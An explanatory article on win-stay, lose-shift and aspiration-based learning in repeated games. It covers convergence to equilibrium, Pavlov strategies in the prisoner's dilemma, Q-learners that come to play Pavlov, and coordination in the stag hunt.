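# Win-stay, lose-shift and aspiration learning in games: when play reaches equilibrium and when it cannot

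## Games, equilibrium and the rule of keeping what works

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Each player chooses among strategies (or actions) and gets a payoff, a number that measures how well that player did. The study of learning in games covers what happens when the same players play the same game repeatedly and change their strategies in response to the results.

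One of the simplest rules a player can follow is win-stay, lose-shift, which means keeping the current strategy after a win and otherwise possibly changing it. A commuter follows this rule by taking the same road until a bad morning, then trying a different one. In some versions, the player doesn't need to know how its payoffs are determined, or even that other players exist. This makes the rule attractive to engineers whose devices must share a radio channel or route traffic without a central controller. Whether players who follow the rule reach an equilibrium, where none of them has a reason to change strategy, depends heavily on the details.

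### Payoff tables, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of strategies. In a two-player discoordination game, the row player picks A or B and wants to match the column player, who picks a or b and wants to mismatch. The term comes from Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the table is as follows, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

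| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Choosing A with certainty is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. For example, the player might choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, drawing afresh each round and independently of the other player. Mixed strategies are evaluated by their expected payoffs. If the column player chooses a with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is q from A and 1 − q from B. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and a profile of pure strategies corresponds to a cell of the table.

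A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player more against what the others are currently doing. It is an ε-best response if its payoff is at most ε below the highest the player could get. A player is satisfied when playing a best response and unsatisfied otherwise. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile at which everyone is satisfied. It is pure if nobody randomises and mixed otherwise.

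The discoordination game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player has failed and would do better by switching. It has one mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one half. Against an opponent who plays this way, every strategy earns one half on average, so neither player can gain by changing.

In a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the strategies it mixes, so it loses nothing by switching among them. This makes the equilibrium fragile. It also means a mixed equilibrium can never be strict, because in a strict equilibrium each player's strategy is its only best response, and a player who changes alone does worse. According to *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), for certain classes of learning dynamics the equilibria that players can find and return to after a small disturbance are exactly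 the strict ones.

### Why best responding can go round for ever

Suppose the two players start the discoordination game at (A, a), and any unsatisfied player switches to its best response. The row player has its match and stays, while the column player moves to b. The row player has then lost its match and moves to B. The column player moves back to a, and the row player moves back to A. After four moves play is back where it began, and the cycle repeats forever.

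Adding inertia, a chance that an unsatisfied player stays put for a round, only slows this cycle down. Inertia is a common remedy for cycling, and it works by breaking up cases where two players keep switching at the same moment and missing each other. But in every cell of this table only one player wants to move, and that player has only one place to go.

The same difficulty arises in all learning in repeated games, where the players choose simultaneously in each round and then collect their payoffs. A player who repeats an action may get a different result because another player has changed theirs. Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024), in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, describe each player's learning problem as a "moving target". Some algorithms ignore this. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, study "independent learners", which use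 a method designed for a single agent and treat the other players as part of the environment. This keeps the computation small, but the environment changes as the other players learn.

### Two origins: Robbins's coins and Simon's house

Win-stay, lose-shift was studied before it was applied to games, in a problem where the odds stayed fixed. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, the statistician Herbert Robbins (1952) considered how a gambler should choose which of two coins of unknown bias to toss next, when each head earns $1 and each tail earns nothing. One of the rules Robbins analysed is to start with either coin, toss the same one again after heads, and switch after tails.

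Robbins treated the tosses as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The four states are the combinations of coin and result. Suppose the coins land heads 80% and 40% of the time. The gambler leaves the good coin after 20% of its tosses and the bad one after 60%, so in the long run three quarters of the tosses go to the good coin. The average income is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70 cents a toss, against 80 cents for someone who knew which coin was better. Robbins showed that the long-run loss from not knowing is never more than 17.2 cents a toss. The worst case is one coin that never lands heads and another that does so about 58.6% of the time. Picking a coin at random and sticking with it can lose 50 cents a toss on average.

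So the rule does fairly well but never settles on the better coin, because a single tails makes the gambler switch. Robbins also gave a rule that closes the gap completely. The gambler normally tosses whichever coin has the better average so far, but also tosses each coin at certain rounds fixed in advance, which make up a shrinking share of the total. In its memoir of Robbins, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) credits him with creating this area of research, now known as multi-armed bandits. His proof relies on coins whose biases never change, whereas the "bias" of a player's strategy in a game depends on what the others are doing.

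The other source is the economist Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited knowledge and computing power could choose sensibly. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that they often sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory one they find. His example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so it does not matter that $25,000 would be better than $16,000.

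Simon called the dividing line the aspiration level, a term psychologists had used since the early 1930s, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). He expected the level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Lowering it tends to guarantee that the search ends, because a seller who keeps failing eventually lowers it to something attainable. Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing" in 1956.

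### What counts as a win

The rule's behavior depends on what counts as a "win", and the literature on games uses the word in different senses. A small game in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009) shows how much the definition matters.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

D pays the row player 1 more than U whatever the column player does, and R pays the column player 1 more than L whatever the row player does. (D, R) is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is strict. At (U, L) both players are unsatisfied, even though (U, L) and (D, R) both pay each player 0.

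One way to define a win is a payoff that reaches a threshold, called the player's aspiration level. With the threshold at −0.5, both players win at (U, L) and never leave, though either could earn 1 by moving. With the threshold at 0.5, both keep abandoning the equilibrium, though neither can earn more against the other's strategy. Because the two cells pay the same, no fixed threshold can make players stay at the equilibrium and leave (U, L). The threshold can also change over time. In *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) make it an average of the player's own past payoffs that gives the most weight to recent rounds. A player who falls short of it experiments with a probability proportional to the shortfall.

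In one of Marden and colleagues' rules, each player remembers a baseline action and the payoff it last brought. The player usually repeats that action but, with a small probability, tries a random one and adopts it only if it pays strictly more than the remembered payoff. Starting from (U, L), a row player who tries D while the column player stays at L gets 1 instead of 0 and keeps D. Starting from (D, R), a row player who tries U gets −1 and goes back to D. Trying another action lets the player compare the payoffs of two actions, which a threshold alone does not. The rule is payoff-based because it uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs.

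**Best response.** Under this test, a player wins when it is satisfied in the sense defined above, so both players lose at (U, L) and win at (D, R). The test is correct in every cell, but it is the hardest to carry out because the player must know or estimate what its other strategies would have earned. Some algorithms use an approximate version. In Dean Foster and Peyton Young's regret testing, a player keeps a strategy that comes within ε of the best available and otherwise draws a new one at random.

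The tests' results differ more when players randomise. At the fifty-fifty equilibrium of the discoordination game, both players are best responding, but in every round one of them gets 0. A player with an aspiration level of 0.5 who judged each round separately would count half its rounds as losses and keep shifting away from an equilibrium strategy. It would have to average its payoffs over many rounds to see that it is doing as well as it can.

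### Games with a way out

Whether unsatisfied players can reach equilibrium also depends on the game. The table with U and D is a potential game, meaning that when one player moves, a single function over the cells changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Marden and colleagues give the function for this table: 0 at (U, L), 1 at (U, R) and (D, L), and 2 at (D, R). A row player who moves from U to D gains 1, and the potential rises by 1. Since every improving move raises the potential and there are finitely many cells, the players must eventually run out of improving moves, which can only happen at an equilibrium. The discoordination game cannot have a potential, because its four improving moves lead back to the starting cell, so the potential would have to rise with each move and still end at its starting value.

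Weakly acyclic games lie between these. In them, from every pure profile, at least one sequence of payoff-improving changes leads to a pure equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example that is essentially the discoordination game with an added way out of the cycle to a pure equilibrium.

| | H | T | X |
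|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **T** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The top-left four cells are the old game with a prize of 2, and players there who always choose their best response cycle through them forever and never reach the equilibrium at (X, X). The only way out is for the row player to choose X at (H, T). This raises its payoff from 0 to 1, but its best response is T, which gives 2. Once the row player chooses X, the column player's best response is also X, and both then get 3.

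Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, gives a neat way to see this. Label each cell with minus the number of improving moves needed to reach the nearest equilibrium. In this game that gives:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **T** | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| **X** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

From every cell except the equilibrium, some improving move raises the number. Milchtaich calls a number with this property a weak potential, and a game has one exactly when it is weakly acyclic. The best response at (H, T) lowers the number from −2 to −5, which allows the circuit to continue.

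Improving moves are still a narrow diet. Win-stay, lose-shift with the best-response test only requires that satisfied players stay, and lets unsatisfied players switch to anything, including something worse. A sequence of profiles that obeys this one constraint is a satisficing path. Every path of best responses or better responses is also a satisficing path, but there are many more. (On pure profiles alone, the allowed steps form the satisficing graph, and a game is generalised weakly acyclic if that graph leads from everywhere to a pure equilibrium.)

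The extra freedom lets the players reach equilibrium in the discoordination game if they can randomise. Suppose they start again at (A, a), where the column player is unsatisfied, and it switches to playing b with probability 0.7 and a with probability 0.3. The row player, still on A, now expects 0.3 when B would give 0.7, and the column player expects 0.7 when playing b for certain would give 1. Both are unsatisfied, so each may switch to any strategy, and in the next step both can move to fifty-fifty, which is the equilibrium. If the column player had best-responded by playing b for certain, it would have been satisfied and had to stay there while the row player moved.

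### Three claims that pass for convergence

Papers on these rules often say that play "converges to equilibrium", and they can mean quite different things by it.

The strongest claim is that play settles permanently. The current profile can be treated as the state of a Markov chain. A set of states is absorbing if the chain never leaves it once inside, and when only unsatisfied players move, every pure equilibrium is an absorbing set by itself. If a finite chain can reach an absorbing set from every state, it eventually enters one with probability 1, because it has repeated chances to do so. In the game with the emergency exit, suppose that one unsatisfied player, picked at random, moves at a time and chooses evenly among its strict improvements. On each circuit, the row player takes X with probability one half, and the column player then follows before the row player turns back, also with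 probability one half. The chance of escaping the cycle is therefore one in four per circuit, and the probability of still circling after twenty circuits is about 0.3%. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues note that weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which randomised better responses with inertia are certain to reach equilibrium.

A weaker claim is that play is at equilibrium most of the time. Marden and colleagues proved this for the benchmark rule in weakly acyclic games. For any probability p below 1, if the players experiment rarely enough, then at every sufficiently late round play is at a pure equilibrium with probability at least p. Play never settles, because the players keep experimenting. With ten players who each experiment 1% of the time, somebody may be off the baseline in almost one round in ten, even if the baseline is an equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning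 Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) explains that some rules in this family reach Nash equilibria, while others lead to the highest total payoff or to efficient outcomes in coordination games, and these need not be the same profiles.

The weakest claim is that a path to equilibrium exists. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved in *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* that in every finite game, from every starting profile, some satisficing path ends at a Nash equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular learner will take that path. In the discoordination game the path above has two steps, but the last one requires both players to choose a probability of exactly one half, and a player who draws its probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 does that with probability zero. Such players can succeed if the test for satisfaction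 is approximate. If both probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55, each player's payoff is within 0.055 of what its best response would earn, and two unsatisfied players who redraw uniformly both land in that range about once in a hundred tries.

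## The prisoner's dilemma with a fixed or moving aspiration level

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The story behind the name has two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can keep quiet or inform on the other. A common set of payoffs is:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium of a single round, and it is strict. The table with U and D had the same structure, but its equilibrium gave the players no less than the cell where neither best responded. Here (D, D) gives each player 1 and (C, C) gives each 3, so players may earn more with a learning rule that misses the equilibrium.

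The four payoffs are T (the temptation to defect, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same dilemma. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

### Three aspiration levels

In the simplest version of the rule, a player whose payoff falls short of its aspiration level always switches to the other action.

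Two win-stay, lose-shift players with an aspiration level of 2 treat payoffs of 3 and 5 as wins and payoffs of 0 and 1 as losses. If they start at (C, C), both get 3 and stay. If they start at (D, D), both get 1 and switch, which takes them to (C, C) in the next round. If they start at (C, D), the cooperator gets 0 and switches to D, while the defector gets 5 and stays, so they move to (D, D) and then to (C, C). Wherever they start, both players cooperate within two rounds and continue to cooperate from then on.

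With an aspiration level of 0.5, a payoff of 1 also counts as a win. (C, C) is still a resting point, but so is (D, D), and players who start at (C, D) end up at (D, D). With an aspiration level of 4, only 5 is a win, so both players switch after (C, C) and after (D, D). Play alternates between the two outcomes forever, and each player averages 2 a round.

In this game a player's own payoff reveals what both players did, so each aspiration level amounts to a fixed reply to the last round:

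| Aspiration level | After 3 | After 0 | After 5 | After 1 | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | D | D | D | Grim trigger |
| 2 | C | D | D | C | Pavlov |
| 4 | D | D | D | C | Lose-shift |

Any level above 1 and up to 3 gives the Pavlov row, and the other two rows cover similar ranges. A player who is content with 1 but not with 0 plays grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. People usually describe this strategy as a threat, but this player doesn't intend one.

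The resting point at (C, C) is not an equilibrium of the single round. Under the best-response test, both players lose at (C, C) and win at (D, D), the opposite of what happens with an aspiration level of 2.

### When two Pavlov players are in equilibrium

Cooperation can still be an equilibrium of the repeated game, in which players also care about later rounds. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

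Two Pavlov players are at (C, C), and one of them considers defecting once. It would get T instead of R in this round. Its opponent, having received S, would switch to D, and the deviator, having won, would stay on D, so both would get P in the next round. After that both would be back at (C, C). The deviation gains T − R now and costs R − P one round later, so it doesn't pay if δ(R − P) is at least T − R, or

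δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 2/2 = 1. A player who defects once gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the next. Because the later loss is discounted, no discount factor below 1 is enough to deter the defection. If T is 4 instead of 5, the ratio falls to one half.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also check the positions that only a mistake would produce. After (D, D), a Pavlov opponent is about to cooperate, so the calculation is the same as at (C, C). After a round in which only one player defected, the opponent is about to defect. Cooperating would then earn 0 instead of 1 and delay the return to cooperation by a round, so it is never worthwhile. When the condition on δ holds, following the rule is a best response from every position, which game theorists call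 subgame perfection.

Grim trigger requires less patience, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. A player who defects against it once earns R − P less in every later round, and with the standard payoffs this loss offsets the gain of 2 once δ reaches one half.

### Mistakes, and forty simulated evolutions

Mistakes do more damage to tit-for-tat, Pavlov's best-known rival, than to Pavlov. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, and it won both of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But if two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0 until the next accident. Over a long game with rare accidents, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 per round, the same as two players tossing coins. Two Pavlov players return to cooperation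 after one round of (D, D), and they average about 2.995 if each errs once in a thousand rounds.

The name Pavlov originally covered more than one strategy. The mathematicians David and Vivian Kraines were using it by 1989, and Kraines and Kraines (1993), *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, describe a family of strategies that learn at different speeds by positive and negative conditioning, as many animals do. In Kraines and Kraines (1995), *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise*, the whole population consists of such strategies. Mutants that learn more slowly than the rest cannot invade, and neither can mutants that learn much faster, which tend to overreact. The version in the table above, which switches immediately after any loss, often does poorly when there is noise.

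The best evidence for that immediate version is Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993). Each strategy in their simulations was a set of four probabilities of cooperating, after a payoff of 3, 0, 5 and 1 respectively. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1). Each of the 40 simulations began with a population that cooperated half the time, whatever had happened before. Strategies then spread or shrank according to their payoffs, and about once in a hundred generations a few players with a new, randomly drawn strategy joined the population.

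According to Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a strategy close to Pavlov won in more than 80% of the runs. The path there could be long. In one run, defectors dominated until a strategy like tit-for-tat invaded after 92,000 generations. A more generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, then replaced it. Still more forgiving strategies drifted in, defectors exploited them, and grim trigger took over. Tit-for-tat invaded a second time, and this time a Pavlov-like strategy replaced it and was still there at generation ten million. (Brembs also points out that the strategy fits Skinner's kind of conditioning better than Pavlov's.)

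Nowak and Sigmund attribute Pavlov's success to two features: it recovers quickly from mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. A Pavlov player that defects by accident against someone who always cooperates gets a payoff of 5, counts this as a win and keeps defecting. This protects a Pavlov population in the long run by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading. In a tit-for-tat population, unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else and can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit them.

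Pavlov is vulnerable to a player who always defects. Against such a player it alternates between C and D, so the defector collects 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, exactly what Pavlov players get from each other, which is the borderline case of the equilibrium condition, δ = 1. The outcome therefore depends on small departures from the pure rule. The winner of the run above cooperated after mutual defection only 94.6% of the time. A steady defector would get about 2.95 a round from such players, who get about 2.99 from each other. Brembs notes that even cooperating 99.5% of the time after mutual defection is enough to make the strategy stable against defectors.

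Nowak and Sigmund's results don't conflict with the Kraineses' because Nowak and Sigmund included only strategies with fixed probabilities, not the gradual learners that the Kraineses studied. Noise doesn't always help cooperation. In another of Nowak and Sigmund's models, which contains only the 16 deterministic strategies, the strategies' shares of the population can oscillate chaotically when the error rate is small, and defecting strategies take over when it is large.

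### Learning by degrees

A gradual learner can follow the Bush–Mosteller rule, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1955. Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied a version of it to the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. In their simulations the players often "locked in" to mutual cooperation, and in some settings they did so in every run. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated the model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008) because the lock-in puzzled them. Under the rule, a player's probability of cooperating can never reach 1, so defection always remains possible.

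After each round a player computes a stimulus s, which is its payoff minus its aspiration level, divided by the largest such gap the game allows. The stimulus therefore lies between −1 and 1. If q was the probability of the action the player just took, the new probability is

q + l·s·(1 − q) after a win, and q + l·s·q after a loss,

where l is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If every stimulus were 1 or −1 and l were 1, a player would simply repeat a winning action and drop a losing one, as in the deterministic rule.

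Macy and Flache studied at length the case where the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the aspiration level is 2. The corresponding stimuli are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. If both cooperate, each player's probability of cooperating rises to 0.625. It also rises to 0.625 if both defect, because each earns less than the aspiration level and becomes less likely to defect. If only one defects, both probabilities fall to 0.25, because the cooperator's payoff of 0 discourages cooperation and the defector's payoff of 4 reinforces defection.

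If both players cooperate with probability p, the average change in p is proportional to (1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²). This is positive below p ≈ 0.37 and negative above it, so on average p moves back toward 0.37. At that point both players cooperate in only about 13% of rounds, and each earns about 1.73 a round, less than its aspiration level.

Players can escape through a long run of mutual cooperation. Each such round raises both players' probabilities of cooperating, which makes the next one more likely, and the run has a positive chance of never ending. That chance is about 44% with a learning rate of 0.5 and both players starting with a 0.9 probability of cooperating. The end of a run sets the players back, but another can always begin. With probability 1 they eventually converge to mutual cooperation, because it is the only outcome that satisfies both players.

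How long play takes to reach the outcome the theorem predicts depends on the learning rate. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times at each of several rates. At a rate of 0.5, both players were almost sure to be cooperating after 512 rounds. At one sixteenth, their probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. The theorem covers both cases, but the slow learners would take too long to reach the predicted outcome for anyone to observe it.

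If players occasionally take an action they did not intend, no run of cooperation can last forever. After each breakdown, fast learners soon return to cooperation, but slower learners take much longer.

With an aspiration level of 0.5, both (C, C) and (D, D) satisfy both players. Starting from 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.5 and no mistakes, about 70% of runs end in cooperation and 30% in defection. With rare mistakes, the simulations suggest that only mutual defection survives in the long run, even from that favourable start. A single mistaken defection near (C, C) pulls both players away from it, while a single mistaken cooperation near (D, D) pushes them closer to it, because the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 4. The players can start to leave (D, D) only if both cooperate at the same time.

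If the aspiration level is above 3, no outcome satisfies both players. Their probabilities of cooperating then keep changing, and how often they cooperate in the long run does not depend on the starting point.

### Aspirations that follow experience

So a fixed aspiration level produces cooperation reliably only if it lies between P and R, and a player who sees only its own payoffs doesn't know that range. If every payoff doubles, to 10, 6, 2 and 0, a player with an aspiration level of 2 accepts mutual defection. Simon expected people to adjust their aspirations to what they find, and this adjustment might bring the level into the right range.

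In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) study two players who each have an aspiration level that follows the payoffs they have received. A player switches action only when its payoff falls short of its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations also occasionally jump at random. Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and the random jumps are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. The result covers the prisoner's dilemma as well as games of coordination and common interest.

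A rough numerical example shows why a tremble disrupts mutual defection more than mutual cooperation. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each aspiration moves 1% of the way toward the latest payoff. After a long spell of mutual defection, both aspirations are close to 1, so both players are satisfied. Then one player's aspiration jumps to 1.5. A payoff of 1 no longer satisfies that player, who sooner or later tries C and gets 0. The other player gets 5, and its aspiration rises to 1.04. When the first player returns to D, both get 1, which is now slightly below both aspirations. If they happen to switch in the same round, they reach (C, C), where the payoff of 3 satisfies both, and their aspirations start rising toward 3.

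Suppose instead that the jump comes after a long spell of mutual cooperation. One player's aspiration rises to 3.5, so it tries D. The other gets 0 and also moves to D, and both then get 1. Their aspirations are still around 3, so neither is satisfied with 1, and they keep switching until the jump has worn off and both are cooperating again. This requires aspirations to adjust slowly. If they fell as fast as payoffs, both players would accept 1 after a few rounds of mutual defection.

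The theorem relies on inertia. Macy and Flache's players have none, so it doesn't apply to them, as Izquierdo and colleagues point out.

Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998), in *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, are less optimistic. For games with two players and two actions, they work out analytically when changing the aspiration level through learning or natural selection leads to an efficient outcome. Their results suggest that in a large variety of social interactions, rules that use only a player's own payoff are not enough to reach one. This doesn't contradict the theorem on slow aspirations, which relies on a particular combination of slowness, trembles and inertia, but it does mean that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to moving aspirations in general.

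One remedy is to let players use other players' payoffs. Posch's *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitatation* studies a large population in which players meet random opponents for one round at a time. If each player takes its current opponent's last payoff as its aspiration level, the population earns the highest payoff that everyone can get at once. The rule is then no longer payoff-based, because players need to know more than their own payoffs.

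### Q-learners that end up playing Pavlov

Pavlov can also emerge from a learning algorithm that has no aspiration level. Bertrand and colleagues study Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. Each number estimates the total discounted payoff from taking that action now and the best ones afterwards. Here the state is the pair of actions from the previous round, so the table has eight entries. After each round the learner moves the entry it just used a small step toward the sum of the payoff it received and δ times the larger entry for the new state. It takes the action with the higher entry, except that with a small probability ε it explores by taking the other one.

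Interest in this question comes from pricing software, because buyers pay more if sellers' algorithms learn to "cooperate" with each other. In Germany's retail petrol market, economists found that pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

Only three symmetric policies in this game are consistent with their own Q-tables: always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat is not. Pavlov is consistent only if exploration is rare and δ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), derived above. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this ratio is 1, so a Q-learner could never settle on Pavlov. In the experiments, defecting against a cooperator earned only 0.2 more than cooperating, and mutual defection earned 1.6 less than mutual cooperation. The ratio was therefore 0.125, well below the δ of 0.6.

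The theorem describes how learners get from always defecting to Pavlov. It requires "optimistic" starting entries, meaning that the learner initially overestimates what cooperation will bring. In an example with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.6 and no exploration, defecting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 and cooperating forever is worth 7.5. The starting entries in this example are 4 for D and 3 for C after mutual defection, and 6 for D and 5 for C after mutual cooperation.

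1. Both players defect, and the entry for D after mutual defection sinks from 4 toward 2.5. When it drops below 3, they try C.
2. Both now cooperate after mutual defection, but they still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two cells. This is the lose-shift row of the table above, the behaviour of players with an aspiration level of 4. The entry for D after mutual cooperation now sinks from 6 toward 4.375, which is what alternating is worth to a player about to defect.
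3. When that entry drops below 5, they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well. They are now playing Pavlov, and the entry for C after mutual cooperation climbs toward 7.5, so nothing makes them change again.

The starting entries have to fall in certain ranges for the learners to reach Pavlov, and in the experiments, breaking any one of these conditions prevented this. If the entry for C after mutual defection were below 2.5, the learners would never try cooperating. If the entry for C after mutual cooperation were below 4.375, they would go on alternating.

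Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners who explore reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the learning steps and exploration rates are small enough. In the formal statement, however, "cooperative" includes lose-shift as well as Pavlov, and lose-shift players cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs for each setting, small steps and little exploration usually led to cooperation, while an exploration rate of 0.2 led to none. They saw the same pattern with a neural network in place of the table. The network trained first against a random opponent, then against itself with less and less exploration, and reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

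The main limitation of the proofs is that they assume both players share one Q-table. This self-play, in which an agent learns against a copy of itself, removes much of the moving-target problem because the opponent's policy always changes in step with the learner's own. Two separate firms would not share a table. For learners with separate tables, Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations from *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023), in which the players move between several strategies but play Pavlov most of the time. No proof covers that case yet. A proof would have to establish how much time the players spend on each strategy in the long run, which is harder than showing that they settle on one.

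Independent learners do not always favour Pavlov, or cooperation. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) analyse learners who hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds and then revise them. In their simplified two-state version of the repeated game, the cooperative equilibrium is grim trigger, and for some discount factors and exploration rates always defecting is also an equilibrium. Making each revision smaller changes how often the learners reach each equilibrium, but not which equilibria exist. Smaller revisions can lead to more cooperation or more defection, depending on the payoffs, the discount factor and the exploration rate.

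## Coordination games: aspiration levels that follow average payoffs

Karandikar and colleagues' theorem covers only two players with two actions each. Chasparis and colleagues extended the model to any number of players and actions, and repaired the original proof, which relied on a continuity property that the learning process lacks. Their main results concern coordination games, in which the players broadly agree about which outcomes are good. They have engineering problems in mind, such as coordinating wireless devices that all benefit when their network stays connected and all lose when they transmit at once.

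### The rule in a stag hunt

In this section a player is satisfied if its payoff reaches its aspiration level, whether or not it is best responding. In every round, each player does the following:

1. It plays its current action and receives a payoff.
2. If the payoff reaches its aspiration level, it will repeat the action. If the payoff falls short, it switches with a probability proportional to the shortfall, up to a cap below 1, and picks at random among its other actions.
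3. It moves its aspiration level a small fraction of the way toward the payoff. This fraction is the step size.
4. With a small probability, the tremble rate, it also shifts its aspiration level up or down by a random amount within a fixed limit.

With a step size of 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago counts about 37% as much toward the aspiration level as the latest one.

The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together (A), while each can catch a hare alone (B). Chasparis and colleagues use these payoffs:

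| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both (A, A) and (B, B) are strict equilibria. (A, A) is better for both players, but B is the safer action because it always gives at least 2, while A can give 0.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, a player switches with probability 0.2 times its shortfall, and trembles are at most 0.05. The players have been at (B, B) for a long time, so both aspire to 3. A tremble then lifts the row player's aspiration to 3.05. Its payoff is 0.05 short, so it has a 1% chance of switching in the next round. The shortfall shrinks by 1% a round, and the row player has about a 63% chance of switching before the shortfall disappears.

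Once the row player tries A, it gets 0 and the column player gets 2. The row player is about 3 short of its aspiration and goes back to B with probability 0.6, while the column player is 1 short and tries A with probability 0.2. The next round is therefore (B, B) with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and (A, A) with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Otherwise the players are still mismatched and the process repeats, so about one attempt in seven ends at (A, A). Both players then get 4, which is more than they aspire to, so they stay at A while their aspirations climb to 4.

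By contrast, play usually returns to (A, A) after a tremble there. If the row player tries B, the players will often land on (B, B) next. But they still aspire to almost 4, so they keep switching, as players with slow aspirations do in the prisoner's dilemma. Their chance of returning to (A, A) is about 4% a round from (B, B) and 8% from a mismatched cell. They can settle at (B, B) only if their aspirations sink to 3 before they return to (A, A), and sinking most of the way takes about a hundred rounds. By a rough calculation, the chance of this is about one in twenty.

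With a step size of 0.001, aspirations fall ten times more slowly, so the players get ten times as many chances to return to (A, A), and the probability that they settle at (B, B) drops below one in a billion. Leaving (B, B) also becomes easier, because a player whose aspiration has risen stays unsatisfied long enough to make several attempts.

### Stochastic stability

Without trembles, any cell of the table can be a resting point. Players stay even at (A, B) forever if the row player has an aspiration level of 0 and the column player has one of 2. Chasparis and colleagues prove that without trembles play always settles in some cell, but the cell depends on the starting point and on chance.

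Rare trembles give each cell a definite long-run share of the rounds, regardless of where play starts. Play stays in one cell for a long time until a tremble dislodges it, then settles in the same cell or another. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the tremble rate goes to zero.

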